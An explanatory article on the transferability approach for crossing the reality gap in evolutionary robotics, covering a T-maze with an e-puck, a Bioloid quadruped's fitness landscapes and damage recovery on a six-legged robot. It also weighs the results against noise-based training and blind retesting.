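Both rules may select a controller that has never run on the robot, so its low disparity may only be predicted. Koos and colleagues added a safeguard for the six-legged robot. They ran the fittest sufficiently transferable controller on the robot, compared it with every controller tested there during the search, and kept the one that had gone farthest. If B went only 600 mm in reality and a controller tested earlier had gone 800 mm, they would keep the earlier one. This requires at most one more robot test and reuses results that the search had collected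 only to train the surrogate.

The final choice is unnecessary for some tasks. In a T-maze, for example, a robot either reaches the correct arm or it doesn't, so the search can stop as soon as a controller succeeds in a robot test, which saves the remaining tests. Walking has no clear point at which the robot has succeeded. A robot that covers 900 mm may be doing well, but that run doesn't show whether another gait would cover 1,100 mm.

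### Why not combine the objectives into one score?

A more familiar way to handle two objectives would be to subtract a penalty for disparity from the fitness:

$$\text{score}(x) = F_{\text{sim}}(x) - \lambda \hat D(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how many millimeters of distance one unit of disparity costs. Any ordinary evolutionary algorithm could then maximize the score, with no layers or crowding distances. The four non-dominated controllers from the example score as follows:

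| $\lambda$ | A | B | F | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,150 | 1,100 | 1,040 | 895 | A |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 1,030 | 890 | B |
| 300 | 400 | 950 | 990 | 870 | F |
| 2,000 | −4,700 | −70 | 650 | 700 | C |

Each of the four controllers wins at some weight $\lambda$: A up to about 71, B from there to 200, F from 200 to 1,500, and C above that. It is easy to pick a weight that gives F using the table, but the experimenter has to set $\lambda$ before the search, when a boundary like 71 would be hard to guess.

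The right weight also depends on how the experimenter measures disparity. If the quadruped's disparity doubled because the cameras recorded twice as often, $\lambda$ would have to be halved to give the same winner. Dominance avoids this problem because it uses disparity only to determine which of two candidates has the lower value, and that is the same in any units.

If the first weight gives a disappointing controller, the experimenter has to change the weight and search again. Deb and colleagues note that classical methods in general share this problem, because each run aims for only one compromise. Here, a repeated search might also need more robot tests, though it could reuse measurements from the first. With a non-dominated set, the experimenter can change the disparity threshold after the search without running new simulations.

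A weighted score has another problem that no choice of weight can solve. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes weighted sums as fully compensatory, meaning that a good enough result on one objective can make up for any result on the other. Suppose the example also includes one of the "exploding" robots from faulty simulations, whose body flies 20,000 mm, and that the worst disparity measured so far is 3.0. The robot's predicted disparity is a weighted average of measured disparities, so it can't exceed 3.0 however far the robot flies. At $\lambda = 300$, the exploding robot therefore scores at least 19,100, higher than any other robot in the example.

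With a predicted disparity of 3.0, the exploding robot scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches about 6,600. At that weight, C, the slowest of the four, already scores higher than B and F. Whatever the weight, the search therefore returns either the exploding robot or C, never F. A disparity threshold of 1 removes the exploding robot and leaves B, F and C to choose from.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that the best candidate under a weighted sum with positive weights is always non-dominated. The reverse, that every non-dominated candidate is the best under some set of weights, holds only if the possible combinations of scores form a convex shape, roughly one whose boundary has no dents. No set of weights can select a candidate in a dent. Here, the exploding robot is so far out on one axis that the straight line from it to C passes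 beyond B and F, which leaves them in a dent. Extra penalty terms or a nonlinear score can select such candidates, but they add numbers to tune.

Mouret and colleagues regard the multi-objective algorithm as a way to apply a soft constraint on transferability. During the search, high disparity counts against a candidate but doesn't disqualify it. A hard constraint would, from the first generation, reject every candidate whose predicted disparity is above the limit. If the initial robot test gave a disparity of 3.0, the surrogate would predict 3.0 for every candidate, and a limit of 1 would reject them all. Under the soft constraint, they all tie on disparity, so fitness and diversity determine which survive, and the next robot test can reveal where the simulator is more accurate. The drawback is that controllers like A take up places in the population until the end, although the final choice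 will discard them.

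## Did it work on a wheeled robot?

In a maze task with a small wheeled robot, the transferability approach found a controller that worked on the real robot in all ten runs. Optimizing in simulation alone did so in three of ten. The difference is probably not luck, but the transferability approach also had more attempts on the real robot, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from those extra attempts and how much from predicting disparity.

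### A corridor, a cue and a turn

The task comes from Jakobi's 1997 paper *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. A Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with infrared sensors around its body, drives up a corridor and passes through a beam of light shining at random from the left or right. At the junction, it has to turn toward the side the light came from. By then the light is behind it, so besides avoiding walls, the controller needs some form of memory.

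Koos, Mouret and Doncieux built their own version for the 2013 journal paper, using an e-puck. This two-wheeled teaching robot is about the same size and also detects nearby walls by infrared. Fitness was the distance covered in the maze plus a 1,000 mm bonus for turning the right way.

The controller was a neural network encoded in 140 bits, the same length as Jakobi's code. In Jakobi's scheme, the network has ten neurons, five on the left and five mirror images on the right. The code describes only the left half, using 28 bits per neuron. Four of these set the neuron's threshold, the input level at which it switches on. The other 24 describe up to three incoming connections, each with four bits for its strength and four for the neuron it comes from. Four bits can encode 16 neurons but only ten exist, so a connection assigned to one of the other six is left out. A mutation can therefore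 add or remove a connection as well as change its strength. Connections can also form loops, which let a signal persist after the light has gone.

Several features of such a network could make it behave differently on a real robot. Every neuron except those that drive the motors is either fully on or fully off, so a neuron that was on in simulation can stay off on the real robot if a sensor reads slightly lower.

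The mirrored halves also give the network no built-in preference for left or right, so any turn has to come from an asymmetry in the sensor readings, ideally one caused by the cue. But a wheel that runs a little fast creates an asymmetry too, and a network that relies on a weak trace of the cue could turn in the direction set by the wheel instead. A robot could also use its position as memory, by drifting toward the side with the light and later turning toward the nearer wall. Jakobi considered this kind of external memory possible but less likely. It would be sensitive to the width of the corridor and to errors in the infrared readings.

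Each search used a population of 200 and ran for up to 1,000 generations, or 200,000 evaluations. Koos and colleagues made ten runs with each method, except for evolution directly on the robot, which they ran three times.

### Ten successes in ten runs

Unlike the general procedure, the maze experiment tested a candidate on the robot only if its fitness in simulation was already optimal. This excluded networks that hit walls or turned the wrong way in the simulator. A run also ended as soon as a controller succeeded on the robot.

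The table compares the transferability approach with the two methods that used no robot data during the search. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

| Method | Use of the robot | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability approach | tests during the search, until one succeeds | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Simulation-only baseline | a test of the winner | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
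| Noise-based method | a test of the winner | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about each rate. It is clearer that the rates differ, because if both methods had the same chance of success, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur only about three times in a thousand.

With the transferability approach, the final controllers scored 1,644 mm on average in simulation and 1,645 mm on the robot. These figures presumably include the 1,000 mm bonus, which would leave about 645 mm of driving.

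The stopping rule explains much of the match within one millimeter, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the method finds accurately simulated behaviors. Every final controller had just succeeded on the robot, so the real average contains no failures. Any two robots that complete the same route through the same maze will get similar scores, even if one drives down the middle of the corridor and the other weaves between the walls. Disparity, which compares the paths step by step, is a much stricter test of agreement. The baseline's real average includes its seven failures, so the two real averages differ mostly because the success rates do.

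The maze experiment also provides little evidence about one of the method's hypotheses, that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability. Every controller that reached the robot had optimal simulated fitness, including the ten that worked, so the search gave up no simulated performance to get transferability. Many different networks can solve the maze perfectly in simulation, and the difficulty was finding the ones that also solve the real maze. A walking robot, which can nearly always go a little faster, is a better test of whether accepting lower simulated fitness helps on the real robot.

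### The methods that learned on the robot

The comparison also included three methods that use robot tests to improve performance directly. Mouret and colleagues describe the maze results as similar to those on their four-legged robot, where the transferability approach did better than all three.

Local search starts with the best controller from simulation, makes small changes to it, and keeps those that help on the robot. This works well if that controller is nearly right. But in the maze, a controller that turns the wrong way loses the whole bonus, and its score gives little sign of which small change would correct the turn.

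Evolution on the robot avoids the reality gap, but wall avoidance, memory and the correct turn must all evolve within a small number of physical trials. A 140-bit code allows about $10^{42}$ genotypes, and most random ones will not even reach the junction. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the method works. If its true success rate were 30%, all three would fail about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$).

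The third method fits a surrogate to the fitness measured on the robot and then searches for controllers with high predicted fitness. The bonus makes this hard as well, because a surrogate that averages measured scores can't predict that any controller will turn correctly until one has done so on the robot. The transferability approach has an advantage because the simulator already rewards the correct turn, so the robot tests only have to help distinguish between controllers that can do the task in simulation.

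### Why did training with noise not help?

Jakobi's "envelope of noise" method starts with a list of the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behavior needs. For the Khepera, these were how the wheels respond to the motors, how the infrared sensors respond to a straight wall, and how the light sensors respond to a bright lamp. The simulator includes everything else only because the program needs some value for it. It varies those values at random between trials, so a controller that depends on any of them will do badly in some trials and be selected against.

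The simulator also varies the listed interactions, but by smaller amounts, because its model of them is never exact. Controllers then have to tolerate errors about as large as those that occur on the robot.

Jakobi took this a long way. The simulator had no T-junction at all. The simulated robot drove up one corridor and then reappeared in the middle of another, facing the wall. Wherever the junction would have been behind it, the sensors returned high, low or random values, depending on the trial. Among other things, the program also varied these quantities:

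| Quantity | Range across trials |
|---|---|
| Corridor width | 13–23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40–60 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5° either side of straight ahead |
| Length of the lit section | 2–12 cm |
| Error added to wheel speeds | about 1 cm/s either way |
| Infrared response | both ends of the sensor's working range |

Noise within a trial can't replace variation between trials, because if the same noise is present in every trial, a controller can depend on it just as it can depend on a wall. In earlier work, Jakobi and colleagues simulated more noise than the real robot had, and evolution produced controllers that used the noise. These controllers did well in simulation but failed on the robot.

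The method worked very well on the Khepera. Jakobi ran a typical evolved network 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned correctly every time, even though the narrowest corridor was outside the range used in training. Sixty successes in a row are good evidence that this network was reliable, with a true failure rate probably below 5%. They don't show how often a new run of evolution would produce a network that good. The e-puck experiment measured that by repeating the search ten times, and three of those runs succeeded, which is consistent with Jakobi's result because he tested only one network.

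Koos and colleagues also tested the e-puck controllers on 180 simulated variants of the maze. Controllers trained with noise solved 83% of the variants, and those from the transferability approach solved 19%. On the real robot, however, the controllers trained with noise succeeded in three runs and those from the transferability approach succeeded in ten.

So the noise worked as intended in simulation. If the real maze had been just another variant, with each of the ten controllers having an 83% chance of success, the probability of three or fewer successes would have been less than one in a thousand. The real robot must have differed from the simulated one in some way that the 180 variants did not cover.

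Jakobi's own theory suggests that the e-puck version may have lacked variation in the simulated wheels and sensors. Koos and colleagues list varying the maze size, the starting angle and the cue length. This prevents a controller from depending on one particular maze, but it doesn't help with errors in the simulated wheels and sensors, which are the same in all the variants. Jakobi also varied the wheel speeds and the infrared response to make controllers tolerate such errors. If the e-puck version left this out, it tested only half of the method.

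Koos and colleagues are cautious about this comparison. They had to re-implement Jakobi's method from descriptions they considered incomplete, and they say the amounts of noise were unspecified. Jakobi's 1997 article does give ranges for most of the varied quantities, including those in the table, but he chose them for a Khepera. A different robot with different sensors would need its own ranges, and Mouret and colleagues objected to choosing them by hand. The three successes in ten are best read as the result of one reasonable attempt at noise-based training, and a specialist might have done considerably better.

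They also caution that training with noise may need more evaluations. Their evidence comes from a 2011 paper by Pinville, Koos and colleagues. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* used a harder maze, entirely in simulation, in which the robot sees a sequence of two letters and must turn left for one particular sequence and right for the others. In 12 of 20 runs, a method modeled on Jakobi's, which drew ten random variants of the maze in each generation, found a controller that solved at least 150 of 180 variants. Those runs needed a median of 1.21 million evaluations.

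Pinville and colleagues' 1.21 million evaluations are six times the e-puck budget of 200,000, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 1.21 million includes every variant as a separate evaluation, so it corresponds to about 121,000 candidates with ten variants each. If the e-puck budget counted candidates, it was the larger of the two. In any case, a controller that solves 83% of 180 variants solves about 149 of them, nearly the 150 that counted as success in the harder maze. Too few evaluations might explain some remaining weakness in simulation, but they don't convincingly explain seven failures in ten on the robot.

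The 19% for the transferability approach is a limitation. Its search used one maze, in simulation and in reality, and none of its objectives rewarded a controller for coping with another. Training on a single maze tends to produce narrow controllers. In the harder task, those that Pinville and colleagues optimized on one variant solved a median of only 3 out of 180 variants. If someone moves the walls after the robot has learned its route, a controller trained with noise is probably the better choice, provided it works on the robot at all.

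Pinville and colleagues, including the three researchers who developed the transferability approach, adapted the same method to this problem. Their surrogate predicts how well a controller will do across all 180 variants from its behavior in one of them, and the search tests one candidate per generation on the full set. The resulting controllers solved a median of 170 variants, compared with 153 for the noise-based method. A search could use both this prediction and the transferability prediction, but that would add another objective to the ranking.

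The choice between noise and measurement is still open. Training across varied simulators is now usually called domain randomization. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared it with measuring the target system, using a simulated pendulum as the target instead of a real one. Even training on a range of pendulums wide enough to include the target was no substitute for a few measurements of it. Rizvi and Tomar limit this conclusion to simulators that are correct apart from two unknown parameters, and expect variation to be more useful when the simulator leaves out some of the physics.

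### Would blind retesting have done as well?

The simulation-only baseline allowed one attempt on the robot per run, while the transferability approach allowed repeated attempts until a controller worked. Some of the approach's advantage must come from the extra attempts alone, and a rough calculation that Koos and colleagues did not make gives an idea of how much.

Assume that 30% of the controllers with optimal simulated fitness also work on the robot, as the baseline's three successes in ten suggest. An experimenter with no surrogate picks one of these controllers at random, runs it on the robot, and picks another if it fails. The average number of tests until the first success is $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. The probability of at least one success within $k$ tests is

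$$P(k) = 1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.83 for five tests. To match the result of the transferability approach, the experimenter has to succeed in all ten runs, which has probability $P(k)^{10}$:

| Robot tests allowed per run | Chance of success in one run | Chance of success in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

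The 2018 survey of policy search gives 15 tests per run for the maze. With that many tests, blind retesting would be expected to succeed in all ten runs. With five tests per run, it would have about a one in six chance of doing so. The transferability approach's perfect record is therefore strong evidence that it works better than a method that tries only once, but much weaker evidence that it works better than blind retesting.

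The calculation depends heavily on the 30%, which comes from only ten runs. At 7%, the low end of the compatible range, blind retesting would need about 15 tests on average, and with 15 tests allowed per run it would have about a 1% chance of succeeding in all ten runs. At 65%, it would need between one and two tests on average, so a surrogate could add almost nothing.

The picks also have to be independent. Controllers from the same final population are often near-copies of each other, so if one fails, the next probably will too. An experimenter could avoid this by taking each controller from a new run of the simulation, which takes more computing time but no extra time on the robot. The transferability approach's diversity threshold has a similar effect within a single run, and would have it even if the approach's disparity predictions were worthless.

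The surrogate's data also make it unclear how much the predictions helped. Since a run ended at the first success, all the earlier measurements came from controllers that had failed on the robot. The surrogate could still learn something from them, because a robot that follows the simulated path up to the junction and then turns the wrong way has a lower disparity than one that gets stuck at the start. The search could then favor behaviors similar to the better failures. But two or three tests provide very little data for a model with six behavior features.

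Local search also gets several attempts on the robot, so its poorer results suggest that extra attempts alone are not enough. But the comparison is only partly helpful, because local search tries only variations on one controller, and if that controller fails for a reason its neighbors share, they will fail too. Blind retesting across different controllers would not have this problem.

The maze experiment had no control that directly tested the surrogate's contribution. Such a control would run the same search with random numbers in place of the predicted disparities, keeping the fitness requirement, the diversity threshold and the stopping rule. If it needed clearly more robot tests to find a working controller, the difference would measure how much the surrogate helped.

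## Did it work on a four-legged walking robot?

The transferability approach found controllers that made a four-legged robot walk 848 mm in ten seconds on average, about twice the 411 mm of the simulation-only baseline. The robot walked nearly as far with them as it did in simulation, but much more slowly than the fastest gaits it was capable of. It is less certain that the approach beat methods that learn directly on the robot, because its authors published two quite different significance levels for that comparison.

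Walking also tests a hypothesis that the maze left open, that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability.

### The robot and its controller

The researchers built the robot from a Bioloid, a robotics kit made by Robotis. Each leg has two motors, one for the upper part and one for the lower, for a total of eight. The experiment did not use the robot's wheels. The researchers simulated the robot with Bullet, an open-source physics engine. Koos and colleagues had already tried the method on an eight-motor quadruped in a preliminary 2010 study and found controllers that walked well and transferred well. The distances below come from the fuller 2013 journal paper.

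Every motor swings back and forth in a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1, $p_1$ and $p_2$, determine the whole gait. Mouret and colleagues give the angle of motor $i$ at time $t$ as

$$\alpha(i,t) = \frac{5\pi}{12}\, \text{dir}(i)\, p_1 - \frac{5\pi}{12}\, p_2 \sin\big(2\pi t - \phi(i)\big).$$

The constant $5\pi/12$ is 75° in radians, the farthest a motor may turn in either direction. The first term sets the middle of the swing. Because $\text{dir}(i)$ is 1 for the motors of the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the others, the two diagonal pairs of legs have opposite offsets. In the second term, $p_2$ sets the width of the swing. The phase $\phi(i)$ is 0 for upper motors and $\pi/2$ for lower ones, so each lower motor repeats the movement of the upper one a quarter of a cycle later.

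With $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, for example, the offset is 15° and the swing is 45° either way. The motors of the front-right leg move between −30° and 60°, and those of the front-left leg between −60° and 30°. With $p_2 = 0$, the robot holds a fixed pose. When $p_1 + p_2$ is more than 1, which is true in half of the search space, the formula gives angles of more than 75°, so the motor has to stay at its limit for part of each cycle.

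If $t$ is in seconds, the legs complete one cycle per second, or ten in a test. The controller has no sensors, so if a foot slips or the robot starts to veer, nothing corrects it.

Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. According to the journal paper, each search kept a population of 40 for 100 generations, or about 4,000 simulated evaluations. The short introduction by Mouret and colleagues gives 200 generations, which would double the number of evaluations.

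### Two maps of the same search space

With only two parameters, the whole search space fits on a square map. Mouret and colleagues used their 5,500 robot runs to map real fitness as well as disparity, and made a matching map from 5,500 simulated runs. The real runs alone add up to more than 15 hours of walking. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had seen the fitness landscape of a real robot next to that of its simulation before. (A fitness landscape is a map of fitness over all possible controllers, with good ones as peaks.)

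This check is practical for few robots, because each added parameter multiplies the number of runs. With two parameters, 5,500 evenly spread points make a grid of about 74 by 74. Adding a third at the same spacing would take about 400,000 runs, or 47 days of uninterrupted walking.

The simulated landscape has four main peaks. The real one is noisier but simpler, and it seems to have only one important peak. Poor gaits fill a large part of both landscapes. Gaits that perform well in both simulation and reality occupy only a small zone, which belongs to one of the four simulated peaks. In one corner, the simulated robot walks very well and the real one very badly, so a search that ends there produces a typical reality gap.

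The highest point is at about 1,500 mm on both maps. The simulator was therefore roughly right about how far this robot can walk in ten seconds, and wrong about which gaits get it there. Someone who compared only the top speeds would have found nothing the matter. (The real maximum may be a little flattering, since the best of several thousand noisy measurements probably owes something to luck.)

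The overlap is a small part of the map, but it contains many controllers that move the robot more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality. Mouret and colleagues compare these controllers with gaits that people tuned by hand. The simulated and real gaits that the researchers watched from the overlap matched well.

This is good evidence for their fundamental hypothesis that a generally inaccurate simulator can be accurate for some behaviors. It comes from trying the whole space, so it doesn't depend on any search algorithm or surrogate. The maps also make the task look easier than learning the disparity of every controller. The search mostly has to find which of four peaks also exists in reality, and a few well-chosen robot tests could be enough for that.

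The search problem for this controller is small enough that an experimenter could try everything in simulation. Mapping the simulated landscape took about as many evaluations as one run of the evolutionary algorithm. The experiment is useful because the search can be compared with a known answer.

### How far the robot walked

The distances in the table are averages in millimeters, except in the last row.

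| Method | Use of the robot | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only baseline | a test of the winner | 1,294 | 411 |
| Simulation with a diversity objective | a test of the winner | 1,379 | 385 |
| Local search | small changes to the baseline's winner | – | 557 |
| Evolution on the robot | all evaluations | – | less than the transferability approach |
| Fitness surrogate, inverse distance weighting | data for predicting fitness | – | more than the baseline, less than the transferability approach |
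| Fitness surrogate, Kriging | data for predicting fitness | – | more than the baseline, less than the transferability approach |
| Transferability approach | data for predicting disparity | 906 | 848 |
| Transferability approach, best trade-off | data for predicting disparity | 1,132 | 1,099 |

Three of the baseline's ten winning controllers transferred to the robot and seven did not, so the average distance of 411 mm is typical of hardly any of them. Mouret and colleagues report a standard deviation of 55 mm in simulation but 425 mm on the robot, which is larger than the average. These figures are about what one would get if three controllers walked around 1,000 mm and the other seven around 150 mm. The simulation-only method therefore either worked well or failed almost completely, and the simulated scores were too close together to predict which would happen.

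With the transferability approach, the average loss between simulation and robot was 58 mm, or 6%. This agreement means more than the match within one millimeter in the maze, because no stopping rule guaranteed it. Errors in individual runs could still cancel out in the average, but errors anywhere near the baseline's 883 mm would be unlikely to cancel this closely.

The average of 848 mm is slightly less than the 900 mm that Mouret and colleagues treat as the mark of a good gait, comparable to hand tuning. The best trade-off, at 1,099 mm, clearly exceeded that. The approach therefore made optimization in simulation usable on this robot, but on average it did no better than a person adjusting the gait by hand.

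Later papers by members of the same group make the contrast look sharper. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis recall that fitness in simulation and reality differed by less than 10% for good gaits from the transferability approach, but by more than 100% for the best individual from simulation. Both figures are consistent with the table if the differences are calculated as percentages of the real distance, which gives averages of 7% for the approach and 215% for the baseline.

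*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) compares the baseline's 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m in reality with 1.19 m and 1.09 m for the transferability approach. The baseline figures are averages, but the transferability figures are that method's best result. By these figures, the approach multiplied the real distance by 2.7, while comparing the two averages gives 2.1.

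The 1.19 m is also hard to reconcile with the journal paper's 1,132 mm, whereas the 1.09 m matches its 1,099 mm apart from rounding. A copying error seems the most likely reason. Cully and Mouret also give 200,000 simulated evaluations for the quadruped, far more than a population of 40 could use in 100 generations. They probably confused it with the maze experiment, which had a budget of 200,000 and which they describe in the same paragraph. The journal paper's figures are the ones to rely on, though the choice makes little practical difference because the loss on the robot is under 10% either way.

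### Does a higher simulated score make transfer worse?

The baseline's failures are consistent with the hypothesized conflict between efficiency and transferability, but also with a simulator that is wrong at random. If 70% of good simulated gaits failed on the robot regardless of their score, a search would fail about 70% of the time however well it optimized.

The second row of the table helps to separate these explanations. It shows a control that added a diversity objective to the search in simulation but used no robot data. The journal paper included this control because the transferability approach also rewards diversity, which alone might have improved the results.

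With the same robot, simulator and task as before, diversity raised the average simulated distance from 1,294 to 1,379 mm, closer to the maximum of about 1,500. The gain did not carry over to the robot, where the average distance fell slightly, from 411 to 385 mm, and none of the winners was both efficient and transferable.

The landscapes suggest why. The simulated landscape has four peaks, and a search can get stuck on a lower one. Diversity makes this less likely, so more runs reach the highest peak. None of the best solutions from these runs transferred, so that peak presumably doesn't exist in reality. The plain baseline may then have succeeded three times only because its search happened to get stuck on the one simulated peak that also exists for the real robot.

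The samples are small, so some of these differences may be chance. The gain of 85 mm in simulation is probably real, because it is large compared with the baseline's standard deviation of 55 mm. On the robot, the standard deviation is 425 mm, so a drop of 26 mm could easily be chance. Even a fall from three successes in ten to none in ten would happen about one time in five if nothing had changed. The data better support a more modest claim, that better optimization in this simulator brought no visible benefit on the robot. This is still the best evidence for the conflict, because the comparison changes only the quality of the search.

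It doesn't show what causes the conflict. Fast gaits may be harder to simulate, as Koos and colleagues supposed, but selection for positive errors would produce a similar result even if fast gaits were no harder to simulate than slow ones.

The clustering of the errors matters more for the method. Controllers throughout one corner of the map transferred badly, so one failed robot test there was evidence about many others.

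The best trade-off reached 1,132 mm in simulation, 87% of the baseline's average, and lost only 33 mm on the robot. Up to roughly that score, a gait could be both fast and accurately simulated. The two goals conflicted only over the last few hundred millimeters.

### What the approach gave up

In simulation, the controllers from the transferability approach were 30% slower on average than those from the baseline. This doesn't matter, because the baseline's extra speed existed only in the simulator. The shortfall on the real robot is more serious. The best real gaits covered about 1,500 mm, while the approach's controllers averaged 57% of that distance and its best trade-off reached 73%. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the approach did not find the optimum in either simulation or reality.

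Part of the reason is that disparity doesn't depend on whether a robot does worse or better than predicted. A gait that goes 1,500 mm in simulation and 900 mm in reality has the same disparity as one that goes 900 mm in simulation and 1,500 mm in reality, if both move in a straight line at constant speed. The search avoids both, although the second is as good as any gait on the real map.

Such gaits are probably common on this robot. The real fitness landscape has one important peak, and only a small part of it also has high fitness in simulation. Controllers on the rest of the peak make the real robot walk well but not the simulated one. They score poorly on both objectives because their simulated fitness is mediocre and their disparity is high.

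The measure could be changed so that the surrogate predicts only how much worse a gait performs on the robot than in simulation. Gaits that perform better on the robot would then not be penalized. But this would recover only some of the loss, because selection would still remove those gaits for their low simulated fitness. Finding them requires a method that gives weight to fitness measured on the robot.

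The approach could also be a first stage, followed by local search on the robot. Its controllers are already in a region of the search space that works well on the real robot, so a few steps of local search might improve them further. The experiment applied local search only to the baseline's best controllers, most of which were outside that region.

### Against methods that learn on the robot

Mouret and colleagues allowed each method about ten evaluations on the robot, with the exact number depending on the method. They considered this small but realistic when someone has to run the trials by hand.

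Local search adjusted the two parameters of the baseline's winning gait in ten steps of stochastic gradient descent, a randomized way of following the direction of improvement. This raised the average real distance from 411 to 557 mm. Mouret and colleagues call the improvement significant but the final gaits much worse than those of the transferability approach. On the real map, a large area of poor gaits surrounds the single peak. A search that starts in that area, far from the peak, has little slope to follow, and ten small steps are too few to reach the peak.

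Evolution directly on the robot ran for five generations with a population of four. This took 20 tests, twice the usual budget but still very few for an evolutionary algorithm.

The other two methods used surrogates that predicted fitness instead of disparity, one with inverse distance weighting and one with Kriging. Both did better than optimization in simulation but not significantly better than evolution on the robot. Inverse distance weighting can't predict a walking distance above the best one measured, so a search for the highest predicted fitness returns to the best controller already tested. Kriging can predict a higher value, but about ten measurements provide little data for doing so.

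Mouret and colleagues objected more generally that a surrogate for fitness is itself a kind of simulator, built from a few runs, and that an optimizer will exploit its errors just as it exploits those of a physics engine. A surrogate for fitness would also have to model the mechanics of walking from about ten trials. A surrogate for disparity does not need to, because Bullet already simulates them.

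That argument should become stronger as controllers become more complicated. It was weakest on this robot because two parameters are few enough to explore by trial and error, which leaves fewer robot tests for a simulator to save. If good gaits occupied 10% of the real map, 20 random tests would find at least one 88% of the time. Even at 5%, the chance would be 64%.

As in the maze, the comparison left out blind retesting, which would mean testing all ten simulation winners on the robot and keeping the one that walks farthest. The baseline's ten winners averaged 411 mm with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so at least one must have walked more than 800 mm. In the rough reconstruction above, the good ones walked around 1,000 mm. These figures indicate that blind retesting would have matched or beaten the average of 848 mm with about the same number of robot tests.

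Blind retesting works here only because the plain search sometimes stops on the right peak. With the diversity objective, no winner was both efficient and transferable, so testing them all would have helped little. An experimenter who improves the optimizer would therefore lose the benefit of retesting, but the transferability approach would still work because it gets its information about the simulator from the robot.

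### How certain is the advantage?

The journal paper found no strongly significant difference between the transferability approach and the methods that use the robot for optimization, with p-values only below 0.1. At that level, a difference this large could appear nearly one time in ten even if the methods were equally good. Read alone, the short introduction by Mouret and colleagues makes the question look settled, because it reports that the approach had the best fitness in reality with p at or below 0.006. That value comes from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of data are equally variable.

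The short introduction describes the experiment slightly differently from the journal paper, with twice as many generations, a fixed schedule for the robot tests and a different rule for choosing the final controller. Its p-value may therefore come from partly different runs, or from a test of a different quantity. The introduction refers readers to the journal paper for detailed results, so the journal's more cautious figure should take precedence.

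The small number of runs is another reason for caution. The transferability approach beat local search by 291 mm on average. With ten runs of each method, that difference would be significant in a t-test at the usual 0.05 level only if the standard deviations were below about 310 mm. The baseline's was 425 mm. If the standard deviations for the transferability approach and local search were around 400 mm, it would take about 30 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A t-test on ten runs is even less reliable when the results split into successes and near-total failures, as the baseline's did.

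The evidence for an advantage over the simulation-only baseline is stronger. The difference is 437 mm. The approach's results probably varied less than the baseline's, because they agreed closely with simulation, but even if they had varied as much, ten runs of each would give a p-value of about 0.03.

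## Did it carry over to more complex and damaged robots?

Later experiments used a six-legged robot with 24 parameters, compared with the quadruped's two, and in most cases the researchers had damaged the robot first. With 25 robot tests per run, the transferability approach usually found much faster gaits than methods that learn directly on the robot. The evidence from a humanoid robot is much more limited.

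### Damage as a reality gap

Some robots carry a simulation of their own body, called a self-model. When a leg breaks, the self-model becomes inaccurate, like a simulator with the wrong friction. One remedy is to work out what broke and correct the model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson did this in 2006 with a four-legged, starfish-shaped robot. It tried 15 simple actions, searched for the body model that best explained the results, and then evolved a gait in that model. According to Koos and colleagues, only half of the runs produced a correct model.

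T-Resilience (transferability-based resilience) keeps the self-model unchanged and treats this simulation of the intact body as an inaccurate simulator of the damaged one. A gait that puts weight on a broken leg will behave differently on the robot than in the self-model, so its disparity will be high, while a gait that hardly uses that leg should still match. By avoiding high disparity, the search also avoids gaits that rely on the broken leg, without having to identify it. This is useful for damage that is hard to sense directly, such as a snapped leg whose motors and sensors all still work.

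The idea had a forerunner in *Online discovery of locomotion modes for wheel-legged hybrid robots* (Koos and Mouret, 2011), which applied the transferability approach to robots with both wheels and legs. Mouret and colleagues describe the result as a fast adaptation algorithm that does most of its optimization in a simulation of a self-model.

As before, the method depends on the simulator modeling some behaviors accurately. Koos and colleagues argue that a six-legged robot with one broken leg still has many such gaits. It can hold the broken leg off the ground, walk on its "knees", or move more as if crawling. A robot with fewer legs would have fewer such gaits to choose from.

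As on the quadruped, the search also discards gaits that work better on the robot than in simulation. Here, those are gaits that suit the damaged body but would make the intact one stumble. Koos and colleagues expected that adapting quickly would mean settling for slightly less efficient gaits.

### What changed for six legs

The robot has 18 joints, three per leg, each with its own motor. One motor swings the leg horizontally, and the other two control its height. Every motor follows the same kind of wave,

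$$\gamma(t) = \alpha \tanh\big(4 \sin(2\pi (t + \phi))\big),$$

with amplitude $\alpha$ and phase $\phi$. The hyperbolic tangent flattens the peaks of the sine. For two thirds of each cycle, the motor stays within 4% of one end of its swing, which gives the robot time to steady itself. Each leg needs one amplitude and phase for the horizontal motor and another pair for the other two motors, which share a signal. Six legs with four numbers each make 24 parameters.

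Each parameter can take five values, so there are $5^{24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$, possible controllers. This space is too large to map as the researchers had mapped the quadruped's. One run of T-Resilience simulated about 100,000 candidates, with a population of 100 over 1,000 generations.

The larger robot also needed a different way to measure and predict disparity:

| | Quadruped | Damaged six-legged robot |
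|---|---|---|
| Length of a robot test | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Position measured by | external motion capture | the robot's own camera |
| Disparity | squared distances between the paths, summed | difference in forward distance |
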